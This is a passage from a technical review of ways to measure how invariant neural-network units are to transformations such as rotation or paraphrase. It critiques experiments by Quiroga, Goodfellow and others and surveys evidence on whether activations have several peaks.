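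Their result applies to column tests because testing whether several groups have the same distribution is the same as testing whether a value is independent of its group label, which here is the transformation. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) explain this equivalence in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*.

The energy distance between two columns gives a lower bound on how much the images' values change on average. An image affects the difference between $F(t)$ and $G(t)$ only at thresholds between its two values, so, by the integral above, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is at most twice the average absolute change per image. If the energy distance is 5, the values change by at least 2.5 on average. However, the values can change by any amount while the energy distance stays at 0.

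Comparing the columns separately within each class can reveal some swaps. If image 1 shows a cat and image 2 a car, the cat's value changes from 0 to 10 and the car's from 10 to 0. The swap is not detected if both images show cats.

#### When the data are symmetric

Column tests also depend on the dataset. In *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) call a distribution invariant under a group of transformations if applying any of them leaves the distribution unchanged. Photographs of galaxies at random angles are an example, since rotating them all by 90 degrees gives an equally typical set.

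If the images have this symmetry, every unit has the same distribution of values before and after rotation. This is true even of a unit that outputs the galaxy's angle, although rotation changes its value for every galaxy. With a dataset of upright digits, the columns for a unit that outputs the digit's angle would differ clearly. A column test can therefore give opposite results for two units that respond to rotation in the same way.

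Researchers sometimes want to know whether the data itself is symmetric. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy apply their tests to satellite measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and to simulated particle collisions. In *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026), Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues test for mirror symmetry when the position of the mirror is unknown, and apply their method to exchange-rate returns.

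Column comparisons are also useful when matched images are unavailable. If two cameras photographed different objects, no row contains the same object under both cameras, so we can't calculate TD. We can still compare the distributions of a unit's values for the two cameras, though a difference might come from the objects instead of the cameras. When we can apply the transformations ourselves, TD is better for measuring invariance.

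## Experiments on trained networks

Nearly all the experiments with these measures on trained networks use variance. Quiroga and colleagues reported NV and its stratified version in 2019. Their 2023 paper focuses on NV because it takes less computation than ND. Neither paper tests ND with a non-squared distance. Quiroga's 2020 doctoral thesis overview, *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks*, mentions an analysis of variants of the measures but gives no results for distances.

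The 2023 paper suggests that many conclusions about NV will also hold for ND, but this follows algebraically only for squared distance. The experiments can therefore show whether comparing variation under a transformation with variation between samples is useful, but not whether another distance would work better than variance.

### Four network designs in 2019

In 2019, Quiroga and colleagues tested four image classifier designs: a simple convolutional network, VGG16, ResNet, and AllConvolutional, which has no fully connected layers. They trained each design on MNIST and CIFAR10, once with upright images and once with randomly rotated images. They then computed the NV of each activation on rotated test images and averaged the values over the whole network.

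| Training data | Measure | AllConvolutional | Simple network | ResNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | NV | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| | Stratified NV | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, upright | NV | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| | Stratified NV | 0.96 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR10, rotated | NV | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | Stratified NV | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
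| CIFAR10, upright | NV | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| | Stratified NV | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Training with rotation lowered NV in all eight comparisons, as expected if NV measures invariance. The drop was large on CIFAR10, but for ResNet on MNIST, NV fell only from 0.74 to 0.70. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may be more complex than MNIST requires. The networks trained with rotation also trained for about twice as many epochs (passes through the training data), so longer training might explain part of the drop in NV.

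#### Why the stratified values are higher

The stratified values are higher than the ordinary ones in every case, because stratifying removes the differences between classes from SV, the denominator of the ratio. The paper states once that the stratified values are lower in every layer, but this contradicts its tables and its explanation of them.

The size of the increase gives a rough estimate of the share of SV that comes from these differences. If stratifying changes only the denominator, the share is $1 - \text{NV}/\text{stratified NV}$. For AllConvolutional trained on rotated images, this is $1 - 0.47/0.77 \approx 39\%$ on MNIST and $1 - 0.44/0.51 \approx 14\%$ on CIFAR10. Across the table, the share ranges from 23% to 39% on MNIST and from 7% to 14% on CIFAR10. These figures are approximate because the published values are averages of ratios over many activations.

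In the invented cat-and-car unit, the gap between classes made up 96% of SV. The average activation in these networks is much less dominated by class, although a minority of units could be very selective without this showing in an average over all layers.

The stratified values on MNIST are close to 1 for most of the networks, even after training with rotation. Rotating a digit therefore changes a typical activation about as much as replacing it with another example of the same digit. This is probably because two upright 7s look much more alike than an upright 7 and an upside-down one. Two CIFAR10 photographs of dogs can differ in colour, pose and background, so on that dataset rotation is compared with more variation within each class.

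Quiroga and colleagues also computed NV for the networks' ten output units, separately for the images of each class. In the networks trained on rotated MNIST, each output tended to be most invariant on images of its own digit. They concluded that invariance depends on the class. However, these networks were about 99% accurate, so most outputs were probably close to 0 or 1 and hardly varied within a class. A few misclassified images could then strongly affect both TV and SV.

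#### Invariance at different depths

In the networks trained on upright images, NV rose almost steadily with depth. In those trained on rotated CIFAR10 images, NV was low in the early layers, higher in the middle and low again at the end. According to the paper's conclusion, invariance increases with depth, but the plots and abstract indicate that the lower layers are the most invariant.

Lin and colleagues (2026) used a score that compares the subspaces activations occupy, and found a somewhat similar pattern in ResNet-101. Invariance was low in the middle layers and recovered to 0.14 at the output, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a vision transformer, it stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. How invariance changes with depth therefore seems to depend on the network's design as well as its training data.

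### Testing NV on one network in 2023

The 2023 experiments used a small network called SimpleConv, which has convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers with the ELU activation function. Its accuracy was above 95% on MNIST and above 75% on CIFAR10. Quiroga and colleagues used three sets of 25 transformations, each including the unchanged image:

- rotations by 25 angles
- scalings by factors between 0.5 and 1.25, applied to the height, the width or both
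- shifts of 5%, 10% or 15% in eight directions

To check whether NV responds to invariance, they trained versions of the network with progressively wider sets of transformations, starting with none. They then measured NV in every version using the widest set. NV fell as the training transformations became more varied. Most of the change was in the fully connected layers, with occasional smaller changes in the last convolutional layers.

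This is good evidence that NV works near the output, where the network's accuracy on transformed images provides an independent check. The earlier layers have no such check, since we don't know in advance how invariant they should become. The test also requires only that a measure move in the right direction, which many distance functions would probably do, so it would be a poor way to choose between them.

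#### How many samples NV needs

To find out how much data NV needs, Quiroga and colleagues computed it on smaller sets and compared the results with those from a reference set of 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations, which gives about 5.3 million values per activation. With 24 images and 24 transformations, the relative error was at most 10.6%. With 385 of each, which gives less than 3% as many values as the reference set, the error was at most 1.5%.

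These errors are for NV averaged over each layer, so individual units could have larger errors. They also don't apply directly to ND, whose precision depends on the distance function and on how the program pairs activations within batches.

#### Thirty random starts

A network's weights start at random values, so two networks can end up with different units even if they have the same design and training data. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of SimpleConv for each combination of dataset and transformation set and plotted the mean NV of each layer. The lines for copies trained on the same combination nearly coincide, but the pattern differs between datasets and between types of transformation. Thirty untrained copies also resembled one another.

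The paper also reports a statistical test of whether the values in each layer have the same distribution in all 30 networks, but it seems to interpret the p-values backwards, treating a high p-value as a sign that the distributions differ. Low p-values are evidence of a difference, and most were below 0.1%, so the test found differences in most layers. The plots are better evidence, and they show that the layer means are stable. The test result is compatible with this, because a test on many activations can detect differences too small to matter.

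Quiroga and colleagues also measured NV during training. The pattern across layers settled within the first one or two epochs. The largest later changes were in the fully connected and final convolutional layers, which mostly became more invariant. Since each 2019 result came from a single trained network, the stability of the layer means makes those results somewhat more credible.

### The comparison with Goodfellow's measure

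The 2023 paper also compares NV with the firing-rate measure of Goodfellow and colleagues and with the ANOVA measure, which classed almost every unit as not invariant.

Goodfellow and colleagues say that a unit *fires* when its value exceeds a threshold. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the unit fires for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The *global firing rate* $G$ is the share of random inputs that make the unit fire. For the *local firing rate* $L$, they take a set $Z$ of inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform each one, and find the share of transformed versions that still make it fire:

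$$G = E[f(x)], \qquad L = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x \in T(z)} f(x), \qquad S = \frac{L}{G}.$$

Here $T(z)$ is the set of transformed versions of $z$. The score $S$ is high if the unit fires rarely in general but keeps firing when its preferred inputs are transformed. Setting the threshold so that $G$ is 1% makes 100 the highest possible score. Some units signal a feature with low values instead of high ones, so the method can reverse a unit's sign first.

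Goodfellow and colleagues score a network by averaging over only the best-scoring units in its deepest layer. This avoids penalising a network that uses some units to represent an object's identity and others to represent its position.

The experiments tested the measure on natural videos as well as artificial striped patterns. In the videos, the transformed versions of an image patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. In a *convolutional deep belief network*, an early type of deep network with some built-in tolerance to shifts, the score for shifts rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second. The score for objects turning in three dimensions rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Networks without this built-in tolerance improved much less with depth.

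Quiroga and colleagues found that this measure often showed less invariance after training with transformations, the opposite of what they expected. But their version of the measure differs from the original in ways that make the comparison unreliable.

**The threshold.** Finding the value that 1% of inputs exceed requires storing all of a unit's activations. To avoid this, Quiroga and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the activations and took the threshold from the fitted curve. This assumes that the activations have a single peak, which they had hoped to avoid assuming by using distances. The following table shows the effect on the earlier cat-and-car unit, whose activations average 10 for cats and 0 for everything else, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

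| Share of cats | Threshold from the fitted normal | Images above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.9 | practically none |
| 10% | 8.4 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.4 | 1.0% |

With equal numbers of cats and cars, the threshold is so far above both peaks that the unit almost never fires, and the score is undefined. With 10% cats, the unit fires almost ten times as often as intended, so the highest possible score falls from 100 to about 10.

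The table uses the upper tail of the normal curve, as the original measure requires. The 2023 paper instead describes the threshold as the value that 1% of activations fall below, though this may be only a misprint. With that threshold, a unit would fire for about 99% of inputs, and no score could be much above 1.

The 2023 formula computes the local rate by averaging over all samples, not just those that strongly activate the unit. This removes most of the measure's ability to detect invariance. Suppose a unit fires for 10% of images and never changes its response under rotation. It also fires for 10% of rotated images, so its score is 1, the same as for a unit that fires at random for 10% of inputs. The original formula gives the invariant unit a score of 10 and the random unit a score of 1.

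If the experiments followed the printed formulas, they didn't test Goodfellow and colleagues' measure. A fair comparison would need the original set of inputs and a threshold based on the actual activations.

Quiroga and colleagues' other objection, based on how the score changes after an activation function, is also weak. The measure showed more invariance after ELU than in the convolutional layer before it, and a fall in variance would, if anything, suggest the same change. In the simple network from 2019, NV itself was always higher after an activation function than before it, which can happen with any ratio.

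### Comparing an image with its augmented version

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as shifted or brightened ones. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, asked whether it makes the internal activations invariant to these changes. For a layer with $K$ activations, they define the distance between two images as the mean squared difference

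$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k(x) - a_k(y)\right)^2.$$

If $x_i'$ is an augmented version of image $x_i$ and there are $N$ images, the invariance score of the image is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{d(x_i, x_i')}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(x_i, x_j)}.$$

The score is 1 if augmentation doesn't change the activations at all, 0 if it changes them as much as switching to another image does on average, and negative if it changes them more. Because the differences are squared, the score is closely related to $1 - \mathrm{NV}$, so these results don't test the argument for using other distances.

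Unlike in NV, every image has its own denominator. We can see the effect in the example table of three images and three rotations by treating the 180-degree version as the augmented one.

| | Original | Augmented | Squared change | Mean squared distance to the originals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 26.7 | 0.85 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10.7 | 0.16 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 26.7 | 0.96 |

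Image 2 has a low score partly because its value changes the most and partly because it lies between the other two images, which makes its denominator smaller. If image 1 had also changed by 3, its score would have been 0.66. Unusual images can therefore score as more invariant than typical ones even if augmentation changes them equally.

Hernández-García and colleagues tested All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers and 1.3 million parameters, on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images with five random transformations. They trained it with rotations, shifts and other geometric changes, and with changes in contrast and brightness. Even so, its layers scored no higher than the raw pixels. The paper shows these scores only in plots.

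This is compatible with the finding that training with rotation lowers NV. Quiroga and colleagues compared networks trained with and without rotation, while Hernández-García and colleagues compared a network's layers with its input. Augmentation can make a network's layers more invariant than they would be without it, but still no more invariant than the pixels.

They then trained a second network to reduce a similar ratio directly. Each batch contained several augmented versions of each image, and an extra term in the training objective compared the distances between versions of the same image with the distances between all pairs in the batch. This term is nearly ND with squared distance, applied to a whole layer. The main difference is that its denominator also includes pairs with different transformations.

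With this term, invariance rose at every layer except the last. Training took about 10% longer, and accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% without the term. Two networks can therefore classify about equally well with very different levels of internal invariance.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) goes further by holding the predictions exactly fixed. It adds features to a network's representation but uses a classifier that ignores them. This changed the distance between the representations of an image and its transformed version. On CIFAR10, the change ranged from 0.51 standard deviations for horizontal flips to 1.18 for cropping and resizing. Features that play no part in the network's decisions can therefore affect a distance computed over a whole layer. Scoring each unit separately makes such features easier to find.

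### Experiments with unsquared distances

Some experiments on whole layers have used Euclidean distance. In the earliest one covered here, Kvinge and colleagues (2022) average the representations of all transformed versions of an image and measure how far each representation is from that average. They then divide by the average distance between different images.

This score differs from ND because it compares activations with a centre instead of with each other. It also has a different scale. If the activations are pure Gaussian noise, ND without self-pairs is 1, but this score is about 0.66 with eight rotations.

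Kvinge and colleagues computed the score with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. They tested four pretrained image networks on mirror images. SimCLR, whose training explicitly rewards similar representations for an image and its altered copies, was the most invariant on both versions of the score. DINO, which was also trained without labels, ranked differently relative to the two networks trained with labels depending on the version.

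The choice of distance can change which of two real networks looks more invariant, as it did for ordinary networks and those with rotation built in. This is the closest evidence to a direct comparison of distance functions, but it concerns the length of vectors and doesn't show whether to square the difference between two values of a single unit.

In *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Motyka argues that correlation may be better than other common metrics for comparing intermediate representations. Changes in scale and constant shifts don't affect correlation. If rotation raises a unit's value by 5 for every image, the correlation is still perfect, even though the unit isn't invariant. This may help when looking for predictable changes, but it makes correlation unsuitable for measuring strict invariance.

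In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026) tested seven networks that turn images of colon tissue into vectors. They used two collections of tissue images at four resolutions and applied six transformations, including flips, crops and changes in colour. They measured the Euclidean distance between the vectors for an image and its transformed version, then divided it by the average distance between the vectors for random images.

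For every network and transformation, transformed images were closer to their originals than random images were, but no network was exactly invariant. Colour changes moved the vectors further than flips and crops did. This matters in practice because different microscope scanners produce slightly different colours. A few coordinates accounted for most of the movement, though every coordinate changed at least slightly under every transformation.

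The denominator in that study doesn't separate tissue types. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead divides Euclidean distances by the average distance between images of the same category, much like a stratified measure. It generates images that preserve a unit's response but differ as much as possible from a reference image in a chosen layer of ResNet50. As intended, the normalized distance in a layer was largest for the images generated to differ in that layer.

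Euclidean distance between vectors gives more weight to units with large changes than the average absolute difference over units does. Suppose a transformation changes one unit by 1 and another by 10. The second unit contributes 10 of the 11, or 91%, of the sum of absolute differences. Euclidean distance squares the changes before adding them, so the second unit contributes 100 of the 101, or 99%, of the sum under the square root. These experiments show that unsquared distances work in practice for whole layers, but they don't test the absolute difference on individual units.

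### Paraphrases in language models

For a language model, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning plays the same role as rotating an image. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal representations of paraphrases across layers. Their similarity is low in the early layers, where the different wording matters most, and high in the middle ones. Random pairs of sentences have a similarity of 0 in every layer, so the rise can't be due to all sentences becoming more alike.

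*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports variances that we can turn into a ratio like NV. It uses correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, with each answer written in five versions, such as alone or after "Simply put". In layer 20 of the language model Qwen2-7B, the variance between versions of the same answer was 242.80 and the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 4,223.64. Their ratio is about 0.06, which suggests strong invariance to rewording.

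However, the experiment measured these variances in a part of the representation chosen because it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. This makes the denominator large, just as the gap between cats and cars did. The rewordings were also mild, since most only added a few words before the answer. Even so, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from these representations did 7.2% worse on the rewordings.

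Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for invariant directions in a layer instead of scoring its existing units. They start with a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect paraphrases, along with sentences that have a different meaning. For each direction $v$ in the layer, they compute

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{\text{mean squared movement along } v \text{ when the meaning changes}}{\text{mean squared movement along } v \text{ when only the wording changes}}$$

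and keep the directions with the highest values. This is like the inverse of NV, so a high value means that the direction is stable under rewording but sensitive to meaning.

Rotating a layer's coordinate system changes the NV of individual coordinates but not the highest values of $\lambda$. However, the directions found may combine many units, so we can't tell from them which individual units are invariant.

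Dasgupta and colleagues tested nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1,400 groups of sentences. They used half of the variants in each group to find the directions and the other half to test them. In an example from a Llama model, the highest values of $\lambda$ generally increased with depth.

They also tested whether these directions affect the models' predictions. They replaced the part of a sentence's representation that lies along the invariant directions with the corresponding part of another sentence's representation. They then measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same.

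| Source of the replacement | KL divergence across the nine models |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.034 to 0.052 |
| A sentence from the same group with a different meaning | 0.337 to 0.427 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.974 to 0.986 |

This is stronger evidence than a low ratio alone, because it shows that the stable directions matter to the model's output. But the rest of the representation, which should reflect only wording, probably still contains some information about meaning. When Dasgupta and colleagues replaced it in one model, the predictions changed by similar amounts whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a different meaning.

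## Are activations in trained networks multimodal?

The argument for distances matters most if real units often have activations with several peaks. Clearly separated peaks seem uncommon. Researchers more often report a single peak, or a spike at zero with a long tail. However, most had other aims, such as making language models faster, and few tested directly for several peaks.

### How to test for several peaks

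*Hartigan's dip test* uses the curve $F(t)$, the share of values at or below $t$. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two separate peaks make it steep, then flat, then steep again. The *dip* is the largest vertical gap between $F$ and the one-peaked curve $G$ that fits it best:

$$\mathrm{Dip}(F) = \min_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_t\ |F(t) - G(t)|.$$

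The test's $p$-value is the fraction of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution that have a dip at least as large. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) explains that the uniform distribution is the hardest one-peaked case for large samples. The dip needed to reject unimodality depends on the sample size, and *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised version with one threshold for all sizes.

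A network has many units, so the test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) divides the significance level by the number of features and again by the number of samples. This correction is more practical here than it was for DISCO's permutation test, because one set of simulated uniform samples works for every unit.

A small second peak is hard to detect. The table shows how far apart two bell curves of equal width must be to form two peaks, and the largest dip they can produce at any distance.

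| Share of values in the smaller group | Separation needed for two peaks, in standard deviations of one group | Largest possible dip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.005 |

We can also fit a *mixture model*, which describes the values as a blend of simple distributions, such as two bell curves. We then check whether two components fit better than one, using a score that penalises extra parameters. *A Quantitative Confirmation of the Currier Language Distinction* (2026) does this for the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. For each of 197 leaves, it computes the share of cases in which the text uses one letter combination instead of another. This share is below 0.2 on 78 leaves, at least 0.6 on 89, and in between on the other 30, and two components fit these data far better than one.

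A better fit with two components doesn't prove that there are two peaks. Two bell curves with the same centre but different widths have only one peak when added together, and they fit heavy-tailed data better than a single bell curve does.

The manuscript study also reports the *bimodality coefficient*, which is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. By convention, a coefficient above 0.555 indicates two peaks, and the study reports 0.661. For neural networks, this rule can indicate two peaks when there is only one. Suppose a unit outputs exactly 0 for 80% of images and its other values follow an exponential distribution, with larger values steadily rarer. The distribution of its outputs has a single peak, at zero, but a coefficient of 0.71.

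### A spike at zero with a long tail

This shape is common after a ReLU. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 95% of the values inside the feedforward blocks of older ReLU language models are zero.

If the values before the ReLU have a single peak and it is above zero, the output has both that peak and the spike at zero. If the peak is at or below zero, the output has only the spike and a falling tail. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained versions of OPT 1.3B, a language model, with four activation functions. With ReLU, the values before the activation function became concentrated around zero and almost unimodal.

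The mean is a poor summary of both a distribution with two peaks and one with a spike and a tail. When the two peaks are narrow, a unit has typical "on" and "off" values, and any threshold in the gap separates them. But if its activations form a spike with a falling tail, the unit has no typical "on" value, so the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### Units that respond to some classes

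In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for units that cleanly separate one class from the rest. They studied AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, using the 721,536 images it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 in the next two layers, which are fully connected.

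None of these 5,210 units gave higher values for every image of one class than for all other images. The closest unit gave higher values for 8% of the Monarch butterfly images than for any image of another class.

One unit shows how misleading a few strong responses can be. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so a common criterion would label it a butterfly detector. But its values don't form separate peaks for butterflies and everything else:

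- It outputs exactly 0 for 596,734 images, or about 83%.
- Its values for butterflies average 39 but range from 0 to 95, and 72 of the 1,241 butterfly images give 0.
- Its selectivity score implies an average of about 1.6 for all other images.

The unit's overall mean is therefore also close to 1.6, although most of its values are exactly 0 and the rest average roughly 10. Only one image in 580 is of a butterfly, so the dip would have been less than 0.001 even if the butterflies had formed a completely separate peak.

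Gale and colleagues found a similar overlap in three units that other researchers had described as bus detectors, from the newer networks GoogLeNet and VGG-16. However, Gale and colleagues didn't directly test whether the activations had several peaks. A unit could fail to separate any single class and still have two peaks, for instance if it responded equally to 50 kinds of dog.

Activations do separate cleanly in some networks. Gale and colleagues show a unit that responds to the letter "j", taken from a small recurrent network trained to recall series of words. Every word containing "j" activates the unit more than any word without it.

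Many studies of selectivity compare only class averages, which can't show the shape of a distribution. For example, the *class selectivity index* in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) is the difference between the highest class average and the average response to the other classes, divided by their sum. Gale and colleagues computed nearly the same index and found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units in AlexNet's second fully connected layer scored above 0.9, although none of them separated a class cleanly. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) used a different index and found that about 5% of neurons in a network's third convolutional layer were quite class-selective, with more in deeper layers.

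### Measuring invariance only on images that activate a unit

If a unit outputs zero for both an image and its rotated version, its value hasn't changed, but this may only mean that the image lacks the feature the unit detects. Jang and colleagues argue that this kind of invariance doesn't help a network recognise transformed images. This is why they leave out images that activate a neuron in neither version. For an image $x$ and its transformed version $t(x)$, the score is

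$$h(x) = 1 - \frac{|a(t(x)) - a(x)|}{a(t(x)) + a(x)}.$$

The score for an image is 1 if the neuron's value is the same for both versions and 0 if the neuron is active for only one of them. The neuron's overall score is the average over the images that activate it.

Images that never activate a unit can make it look more invariant than it is. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 90% of images under every transformation. For each of the remaining images, it outputs 10 or 0 with equal probability under each transformation. TV is then 2.5 and SV is 4.75, so NV is 0.53 and the unit looks partly invariant. On the images that can activate it, TV and SV are both 25 and NV is 1, the same as for noise. The inactive images lower TV more than SV because SV also includes the difference between inactive and active images.

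Jang and colleagues tested AlexNet on photographs of 388 people's faces, using 12 transformations from four families: colour, noise, filters such as blurring, and geometric changes such as rotation. They also tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, with four of the transformations. They trained each network with only one transformation.

Between 1% and 20% of images activated a typical neuron, and each image activated 10% to 20% of the neurons. The threshold for activity was set so that switching off the inactive neurons would barely affect accuracy. Switching off the active neurons instead left accuracy very low, though still above chance. This is good evidence that the score covers most of the activity the network relies on. By contrast, a threshold at the top 20% of a unit's values left out activity that mattered for accuracy, even though it was far looser than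 Goodfellow and colleagues' 1%.

The neurons were almost equally invariant for categories that had been transformed in training and those that hadn't, except when there was little invariance at all. Their invariance also correlated with accuracy on transformed images from the categories that hadn't been transformed in training. Invariance rose roughly twice as much for local transformations, such as blurring, as for geometric ones. The Inception network showed the same general pattern on faces.

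The result supports looking at active images separately, but it doesn't show that we need a different distance function. We could restrict the sample-transformation matrix to those images and still use variance.

### Hidden states and neurons in language models

Several studies of language models report activation distributions with a single peak. Liu and colleagues plotted activations from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B on ordinary web text. The values entering the attention and feedforward parts of each block roughly followed a bell curve, while the values inside those parts had the sharper peak and heavier tails of a Laplace distribution. All the distributions were centred on zero, and some included extreme values.

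*Expected Attention* (2025) also found that the values entering the feedforward parts of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B mostly had single-peaked, bell-shaped distributions, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that the values inside the feedforward part of layer 8 in Qwen3-8B had a sharp, Laplace-like peak at zero. For most of the models they tested, ignoring the 70% of these values closest to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3%. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the hidden states of modern models often contain many near-zero values.

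These plots are weak evidence about individual units, because they combine the values of thousands of units. For example, every unit could switch between two values, $c$ and $-c$, with $c$ differing from unit to unit. Each unit's histogram would then have two peaks, but the combined histogram could still be a smooth bell curve.

#### Separate classes within one unit

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They examined individual units of hidden states, mostly in the second-to-last layer, and sorted each unit's values by the class of the text, such as sports or business news. Within a class, the values usually followed a bell curve, but the centre often differed between classes, as in the earlier cat-and-car example.

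Their main test of shape is lenient. A unit passes if its cumulative curve is never more than 0.1 away from that of a bell curve, and more than 90% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B passed on every dataset. Two equal peaks four standard deviations apart would also pass, with a maximum difference of 0.099. Kurtosis is more informative. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 1.7 for those two peaks, and the averages for Llama ranged from 3.2 to 4.0. A typical unit therefore doesn't have two equal peaks within a class, although an average could hide exceptions.

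How much the classes overlap depends heavily on the model. The table shows the share of comparisons between two classes in which a unit's values overlapped by less than 25%.

| Type of text | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles, 14 topics | 86% | 67% | 27% |
| News, 4 topics | 52% | 23% | 18% |
| Messages expressing different emotions | 56% | 22% | 4% |

Haider and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 but used the pretrained Llama without fine-tuning it, which may explain part of the difference. In GPT-2, the classes overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. Even when two classes are well separated, values from other classes can fill the gap between them, so the unit's full distribution may still have one broad peak.

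#### Neurons that respond to particular languages

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares feedforward neurons across seven languages, using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each. For each neuron and pair of languages, it measures the area shared by the two distributions of activation values. It selects the 1% of neurons with the clearest separation between one group of languages and the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,972 of the selected neurons separate one language from the other six. Because the 1% is a chosen cut-off, we can't use it to estimate how common multimodal neurons are.

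The separation takes four forms. The selected language may be the only one with positive values or the only one with negative values. Or all the languages may have positive values, or all negative, with the selected language's values shifted from the rest. Counting how often a neuron is positive can miss most of these patterns. For English, between 63% and 72% of the selected neurons had a negative average.

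These neurons affect what the model can do. In Llama, replacing each neuron's value with its average over the other languages reduced reading-comprehension accuracy in the selected language by 4.9 percentage points on average and barely affected the other languages.

But separation between languages doesn't always produce separate peaks. For the selected neurons, the average value for the target language differed from the average for the others by about 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. If each language has the same amount of text, its values follow a bell curve of the same width, and the other six languages share the same average, then the target language forms its own peak only when the difference is more than about 2.1 standard deviations of all the values combined, or 3.2 standard deviations of a single language's values. Many of these neurons may therefore have one main peak with a bulge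 on one side.

The choice of measure also affected which neurons the method selected. Several measures with a fixed maximum selected almost the same neurons as the shared area did, but energy distance, which grows with the scale of the activations, selected different ones.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A layer's individual units are often hard to interpret, so researchers also look for directions that combine many units. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) describes the idea of writing an activation vector $x$ as

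$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the learned directions, $\alpha$ contains their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Most entries of $\alpha$ are zero for any given input. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to find such directions, which researchers call *features*.

A feature that is active on few inputs has a large spike at zero. Its nonzero values could form a separate peak or a falling tail, and we can't tell which from the proportion of zeros alone. None of the studies covered here tests this.

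Some features are "dead", meaning they are never active on the test data. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the outputs of CLIP, which represents images and text, and CLAP, which represents audio and text. It compares training methods partly by how many dead features they produce. Dead features need the same special rule as dead units, whatever distance we choose.

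### One input under many transformations

Nearly all this evidence concerns how activations vary between inputs, down the columns of the sample-transformation matrix, so it bears mainly on SV and SD. TV and TD depend on how a unit's values are distributed along a row, where one input undergoes many transformations. There seem to be no published plots or tests of that distribution.

The closest evidence comes from a second score that Jang and colleagues computed for each neuron. The score is 1 if the neuron responds only to transformed images and −1 if it responds only to the originals. For rotation, scores in the second-to-last layer of AlexNet were widely spread. Some neurons responded mostly to the rotated images, some mostly to the originals, and others fell in between. This suggests that some neurons switch on or off when an image rotates. But each comparison used only two versions of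 an image, so it can't show whether a neuron's response would change suddenly or gradually over a full set of rotations.

The final outputs of Quiroga and colleagues' classifiers could plausibly have two peaks, because an output could jump between values near 0 and 1 when rotation changes the predicted class. The published variances measure only the size of the changes.

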